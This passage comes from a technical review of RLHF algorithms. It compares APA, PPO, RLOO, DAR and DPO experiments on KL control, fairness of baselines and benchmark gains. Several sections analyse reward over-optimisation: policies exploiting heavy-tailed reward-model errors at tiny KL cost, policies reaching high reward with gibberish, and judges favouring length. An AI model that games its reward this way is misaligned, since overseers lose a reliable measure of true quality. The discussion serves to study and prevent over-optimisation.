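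Li and colleagues attribute the result to the direction of the divergence, but the stored responses may matter more, because they keep producing a gradient however rare they become under the policy. Neither APA's restoring force nor a penalty estimated from fresh samples can bring back a response that the policy has stopped producing. This is also true of GRPO's $k_3$ term, even though its gradient is that of a forward KL.

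### What a small KL divergence does not guarantee

In the earlier joke example, two policies had the same KL and reward, even though one told a single joke and the other told 50. A small KL can also fail to prevent over-optimisation if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

Suppose the initial policy produces a worthless response once in $10^{12}$ samples, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000,000. A policy that gives this response 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by 1,000. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is only 0.02 nats. The KL divergence needed to make a response common grows with the logarithm of the response's initial rarity. If the reward model's errors grow faster than that as responses get rarer, a policy can reach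 any average reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They also showed that loosening the KL penalty does improve responses when the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. The reward models they measured appeared light-tailed, so the general result is more a warning against treating KL as a guarantee than a diagnosis of ordinary RLHF. Capping the reward model's scores removes the extreme case, but not over-optimisation in general.

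Chi-squared divergence gives a stronger guarantee. With $\rho$ as the trained policy's probability for a response divided by the initial policy's,

$$\chi^2(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{init}}}\big[\rho(y)^2\big] - 1.$$

In the example this is about a million. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, training can raise the average error by at most the square root of the product of $\chi^2$ and the variance of the errors under the initial policy. If that variance is 1, keeping $\chi^2$ at or below 0.01 limits the rise to 0.1, however the errors are distributed.

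Audrey Huang and colleagues built a method on this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (ICLR 2025). The method modifies DPO, so it learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, and it penalises a mixture of chi-squared and KL divergence. Their guarantee requires the data to cover only the good policy one hopes to match, not every policy that training might consider.

The best policy under such a mixture satisfies

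$$\log\rho(y) + \rho(y) = \frac{r(x,y) - c}{\lambda},$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the equation that Sakhi and colleagues derived for squared-error losses, with their multiplier $\nu$ equal to 1. A squared-error loss fitted fully to one batch distribution therefore behaves as if it had a chi-squared penalty whenever $\nu$ is positive, which is the case with a mean-reward baseline. Adding the penalty explicitly would be much harder for long responses, because whole-response probability ratios vary too much for a reliable estimate of $\chi^2$. The implicit penalty needs no such estimate, but it measures distance from the policy that generated the data. It protects the initial policy only in the first round, or when training keeps using the initial policy's own responses.

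## How the alternatives compare with PPO in experiments

A convincing comparison with PPO would compare rewards at equal KL divergence, use a judge not used in training, repeat each run with several random seeds, tune PPO as carefully as the alternative, and measure diversity directly. None of the comparisons in this section does all five.

### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing methods at equal KL matters because a policy usually earns more reward the further it moves from the initial policy. Suppose one method ends with a reward of 1.2 at 10 nats and another with 1.4 at 25 nats. The second may be better, or it may just have moved further. To find out, one needs the second method's reward at 10 nats, which can be read from a plot of reward against KL but not from a plot of reward against training steps.

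For a fair comparison, both methods also need to use the same reference policy. *SALSA*, from Apple, averages the weights of two fine-tuned models and uses the result as the reference. It beats PPO on several chat benchmarks, but it also lets the policy move further in KL, so some of its advantage could come from a looser constraint.

A judge that was not used in training avoids rewarding the policy for exploiting flaws in the training reward, though it may have biases of its own. Language models used as judges often favour long responses, so a comparison should also report response lengths.

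Several seeds are necessary because PPO fails intermittently. If PPO collapses in one run out of five, an experiment has a 64% chance of missing the problem with two seeds and a 51% chance with three. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) sets a good example. It describes a PPO pipeline for summarising Reddit posts, with four seeds per model and an analysis of the runs that failed. It also lists more than 20 implementation details that matter, which suggests how easily a PPO baseline can go wrong.

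### APA against PPO

Zhu and colleagues compared APA with PPO and AWR on three kinds of data. The largest set of runs used dialogues in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. For these runs, the researchers trained Pythia models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters, with three seeds per size. A 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dialogues scored the responses.

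APA reached the highest reward at all three model sizes. PPO's reward began to fall partway through training on the two smaller models, while APA and AWR stayed stable. APA's KL divergence from the initial policy was similar to PPO's or lower, except at 6 billion parameters, where it was slightly higher.

PPO became more stable as the models grew, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of size because the larger models were also trained with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. Zhu and colleagues suggest batch size as a possible explanation.

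Zhu and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on data from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each answer's score was based on the logarithm of its upvotes, with an extra point if the person who asked had accepted it. The researchers adjusted the settings until the algorithms had similar KL divergences. APA quickly reached a higher reward than PPO or AWR, and AWR was unstable at every setting they tried.

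This is the best of the APA experiments because it had a second judge, GPT-4. It compared pairs of answers, using the answer users had preferred as a reference, and rated APA above both PPO and the supervised model. The text doesn't give the win rates or the number of comparisons, so the size of the advantage is hard to assess.

On Reddit summaries, with models of 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, APA needed fewer samples than PPO to gain reward and kept KL lower. On Dolly, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, APA improved the initial model and PPO did not. Both experiments used two seeds. For the Dolly run, Zhu and colleagues raised APA's λ from 0.1 to 1 to stabilise training but left PPO at the trlX library's defaults. A stronger KL penalty might have helped PPO too.

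Most of these comparisons are weaker because they relied on default settings. Zhu and colleagues did give PPO a separate value network instead of trlX's usual extra output on the policy, which should have helped PPO. But they describe no other search for good PPO settings outside the StackExchange runs.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how the KL penalty affected PPO, using the smallest Pythia model and one seed. With the adaptive controller, reward dropped mid-run. Without any penalty, PPO reached a higher reward than APA, but at a much higher KL divergence. They blame the controller for the drop, which is plausible given the delay described earlier. However, they also saw instability without the controller, so it cannot be the only cause.

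A matching test of APA, again with one seed, compared λ = 0.1 with λ = 1. The larger value kept the policy closer to the initial one and lowered the final reward. This supports the claim that λ directly controls the trade-off between reward and deviation from the initial policy, but testing two values on one small model gives little guidance for choosing λ in other settings.

APA's drop in performance on a fixed set of dialogues, described earlier, also comes from an experiment with a single seed. AWR did better on those dialogues but gained little over supervised fine-tuning.

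The abstract says that APA beats PPO "when a separate reward model is employed as the evaluator", but the captions of the reward curves say that the scores come from the same reward model used in training. The curves therefore show that APA is good at raising the score it trains on, but the higher score could reflect either better responses or over-optimisation. The same doubt applies to penalty-free PPO's lead over APA.

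The abstract also says that APA improves the model "without collapsing to deterministic output". The paper measures neither entropy nor diversity, so the only evidence for this claim is KL, which offers some support. To be fully deterministic at a divergence of 6 nats (the target for PPO's controller in the StackExchange runs), a policy would need to always give one response that the initial policy gave at least $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%, of the time, and few responses of a hundred tokens are that common.

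A policy can still lose much of its variety within that limit. Suppose each of 128 tokens is a choice between two options, and training raises the probability of the more likely option from 0.80 to 0.91. The KL divergence over the whole response is only 5.8 nats, but the entropy falls from 64 to 39 nats. Low KL is therefore evidence against total collapse, but a poor measure of how much variety remains.

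In its commentary, appliedAI calls it premature to treat APA as the new state of the art. It notes that policies trained without a KL penalty have earned high rewards with gibberish. It finds APA clearly better than PPO on the smaller models, but says APA tends to drift further from the initial policy as models grow. It also wants tests on standard downstream tasks, which Zhu and colleagues did not run. The GPT-4 comparison partly addresses this criticism, but only for one model and one dataset.

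### Starling: from APA to PPO

APA's best-known use outside the original experiments is Starling-LM-7B-alpha, a chat model that Zhu, Frick and colleagues at UC Berkeley released in November 2023. They trained a reward model on responses that GPT-4 had ranked, then used APA to fine-tune an existing chat model, Openchat 3.5.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Openchat 3.5 | Starling alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
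| MT-Bench | GPT-4's rating of multi-turn conversations, out of 10 | 7.81 | 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval | How often a model judge prefers the response to a reference response, in % | 88.51 | 91.99 |
| MMLU | Accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions, in % | 64.3 | 63.9 |

The results show that APA can train a competitive chat model of this size, which the original experiments left open. They are weaker evidence that the model's responses improved. GPT-4 both ranked the training data and judged MT-Bench, so the reward and the benchmark scores reflected the same preferences. The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* notes that the model was weak at reasoning and mathematics. Its MMLU score, which does not depend on a model's preferences, fell slightly.

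The scores also don't show how APA compares with PPO, because there was no PPO run from the same starting point. The model card lists the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model as trained with PPO, and it scored only 6.86 on MT-Bench. But that model had a different base model, training data and reward model.

Zhu, Frick and colleagues report in *Starling-LM-7B-beta* that they trained the successor with PPO instead of APA, and that it scored 8.12 on MT-Bench, 0.03 points more than the APA version. They give no reason for the switch. They also changed the initial model and moved to a reward model with 34 billion parameters, so the gain can't be credited to PPO. The switch does show that all five developers of the APA version were willing to go back to PPO once they had a new reward model and training pipeline.

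### RLOO and Direct Advantage Regression

He et al. (2025) ran a broader comparison when they introduced Direct Advantage Regression (DAR), the weighted-likelihood method with two KL penalties. They trained Qwen2-7B on Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored each response from 1 to 10, instead of a reward model trained on human comparisons.

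GPT-4-Turbo then compared each trained model's responses with those of the initial model on 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won, averaged over three seeds. In the best-of-*n* baseline, the model samples four responses and is trained to imitate the highest-scoring one.

| Method | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
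| PPO | 65.9 | 72.9 | 82.2 |
| RLOO | 80.2 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
| Fine-tuning on best-of-*n* | 98.1 | 88.3 | 84.4 |
| DAR | 98.3 | 92.7 | 85.8 |

The experiment has an outside judge and several seeds, but its PPO baseline is poor. He and colleagues say they never obtained a PPO policy that performed well on all three datasets. They tried four learning rates and four penalties for responses that failed to end properly, all on the helpful dialogues. Their value network was an extra output on the policy, and they say a separate network might work better. The table therefore shows that RLOO and DAR were easier to get working than PPO, but not what a good PPO run would have scored.

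The comparison between RLOO and DAR is more informative, though differences in length complicate it too. On summaries, DAR's outputs averaged 250 characters and RLOO's 162. The imitation baseline matched DAR's win rate with summaries of 409 characters, so GPT-4-Turbo may have favoured longer summaries, or at least the extra detail they allow. On helpful dialogue, DAR won by four points with slightly shorter responses than RLOO, which is better evidence in its favour. He and colleagues used length as a sign of over-optimisation and did not report KL or diversity.

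DAR's lead almost disappeared in a second experiment, which started from a finished chat model and used a reward model trained on human preferences. On MT-Bench, the initial model scored 8.40, RLOO 8.50 and DAR 8.53, with an uncertainty of about 0.07 on each trained model's score. The experiment did not include PPO because of its earlier results.

In one DAR ablation, reducing the number of responses per prompt from four to one barely hurt performance, even though a single response provides no group mean to compare against. Normalising rewards across the batch may therefore be enough of a baseline in this setting. But the same 72-billion-parameter model supplied the training reward and judged the ablations, so these results deserve less weight than those in the main table.

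### REBEL, A*-PO and OAPL

Studies of the squared-error losses on whole responses report results at least as good as PPO's or GRPO's, often with less computation. In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues found that their method matched or beat PPO on summarisation. Brantley and colleagues found that A*-PO was competitive with PPO, GRPO and REBEL on mathematics, while cutting training time by up to half and peak memory by more than 30%. These savings make A*-PO worth considering when an exact checker is available, but they are unrelated to whether it avoids collapse.

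Ritter and colleagues report that OAPL beat a version of GRPO that uses importance ratios on competition mathematics, even though GRPO had the advantage of training on much fresher responses. On programming, OAPL matched DeepCoder, a publicly released model, with about a third as many generated responses. DeepCoder came from a separate project, so differences in data and implementation could also affect that comparison.

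OAPL also improved the chance of success within many attempts, which is the closest these comparisons come to testing for lost variety. Later tests by Sakhi and colleagues compared baselines within this family of losses but did not include PPO. They found that OAPL's original form collapsed at some settings.

### How much better PPO gets with careful tuning

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured how much a PPO baseline depends on its settings. They started with a standard implementation and a batch size of 64, then cumulatively added advantage normalisation, a much larger batch, and a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one as a moving average of its weights.

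The next table shows the effect on APPS and CodeContests, two collections of competitive programming problems where tests check each solution. The model is Code Llama with 34 billion parameters, and the figures are percentages of problems solved within the stated number of attempts.

| Training | APPS, introductory, 5 attempts | CodeContests, 10 attempts | CodeContests, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
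| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 0.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Normalised advantages | 38.1 | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| Larger batch | 42.3 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| Moving reference | 44.4 | 6.8 | 21.4 |

On APPS, basic PPO scored less than half as high as the model it started from, while tuned PPO beat that model by almost six points. A new method could therefore beat basic PPO by 20 points and still be no better than supervised fine-tuning.

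In the CodeContests columns, basic PPO's results resemble mode collapse. It solved more problems than the supervised model in 10 attempts but fewer in 1,000, as one would expect from a policy that had lost variety. Normalising advantages reversed the drop at 1,000 attempts, and the other two changes raised that score further. Xu and colleagues did not measure diversity directly, so the drop may also reflect problems that basic PPO could no longer solve. Either way, changes within PPO removed a symptom that people often cite as a reason to replace it.

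On ordinary dialogue, the same changes made little difference. The score from a reward model not used in training rose from 0.532 to 0.706 with basic PPO, and only to 0.718 with all three changes. Untuned PPO may be an adequate baseline for some RLHF tasks. However, the batch sizes of 8, 2 and 1 in the Pythia experiments are far below the 64 that Xu and colleagues consider small. APA did better than PPO at the same batch sizes, so it may be the better choice when limited memory requires small batches. Those experiments do not show whether it would still do better with large batches.

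Xu and colleagues compared tuned PPO with DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. In a dialogue task using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. PPO's lead was smaller, at 36% to 28%, against an iterative version of DPO that generates new responses and has a reward model label them.

The gap was wider on code. With the 34-billion-parameter model, PPO scored 44.4% on the introductory APPS problems, supervised fine-tuning 38.6%, and iterative DPO 34.2%. But PPO helped only when the model was large. With 7 billion parameters, it scored 29.4%, slightly less than supervised fine-tuning.

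Part of PPO's advantage over DPO comes from sampling new responses during training. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The initial policy gives the first and second with 50% probability each and never gives the third, and the only preference pair favours the first over the second. DPO's loss depends only on those two responses, and it is as low as possible once the second has a probability of zero, even if the policy gives the third 90% of the time. PPO's KL penalty rules out such a policy because the initial policy never gives the third response.

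In a safety experiment, DPO trained on a fixed dataset produced safe responses 71.8% of the time. Further rounds of training on new responses raised this to 99.9%, about the same as PPO. DPO's responses were still much less helpful than PPO's, so stale data was not the only problem. APA, RLOO and A*-PO all train on fresh responses, so PPO's lead over ordinary DPO may not extend to them.

A second study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found a smaller advantage for PPO, which beat DPO by up to 2.5% on mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. It also found that the quality of the preference data mattered more than the algorithm. Lambert, a co-author, reports in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, better preference data added 2.9 points to the average score, and switching from DPO to PPO on the same data added 1.2.

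A larger reward model and more reasoning prompts, two changes practitioners often recommend, did not reliably improve results further. Lambert adds that the PPO models were still long-winded and "a little unhinged" despite high AlpacaEval scores, and that early attempts to repeat the success on other base models had gone less well. PPO settings that work for one model may therefore not suit another.

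In 2025 experiments by Yuan and colleagues on long reasoning tasks, PPO overtook GRPO after they fixed PPO's value network.

### The results side by side

The table puts the main results together. A positive gain favours the method in the first column, and points are percentage points.

| Method | Model | Data | Baseline | Gain | KL | Diversity measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA | Pythia, 125 million and 1 billion | Helpful and harmless dialogue | PPO | Higher training reward, no mid-run drop | Similar or lower | No |
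| APA | Pythia, 6 billion | Helpful and harmless dialogue | PPO | Higher training reward | Slightly higher | No |
| APA | LLaMA, 7 billion | StackExchange | PPO | Higher training reward; GPT-4 preferred it | Matched | No |
| APA | 2.7 and 6 billion | Reddit summaries | PPO | Higher training reward from the same data | Lower | No |
| RLOO | Qwen2, 7 billion | Reddit summaries | PPO | 14 points in win rate | Not reported | No |
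| DAR | Qwen2, 7 billion | Reddit summaries | PPO | 32 points in win rate | Not reported | No |
| Tuned PPO | Llama 2, 7 billion | Helpful and harmless dialogue | DPO | 42% wins, 30% losses | Not reported | No |
| Tuned PPO | Code Llama, 34 billion | APPS, introductory | Iterative DPO | 10 points within 5 attempts | Not reported | Only through repeated attempts |
| PPO with a repaired value network | Qwen, 32 billion | Competition mathematics | GRPO | 6 points in accuracy | No penalty | Only through repeated attempts |

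Gains in different rows are not comparable because the judges and scales differ. Each gain also depends on how good its PPO baseline was. On the introductory APPS problems, three changes to PPO's settings moved its score by 26 points. RLOO's lead over PPO was smaller, at 14 points, and He and colleagues considered their own PPO baseline unsatisfactory. The StackExchange row is the strongest single result for APA over PPO because only it has matched KL and an outside judge, but it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and does not measure diversity.
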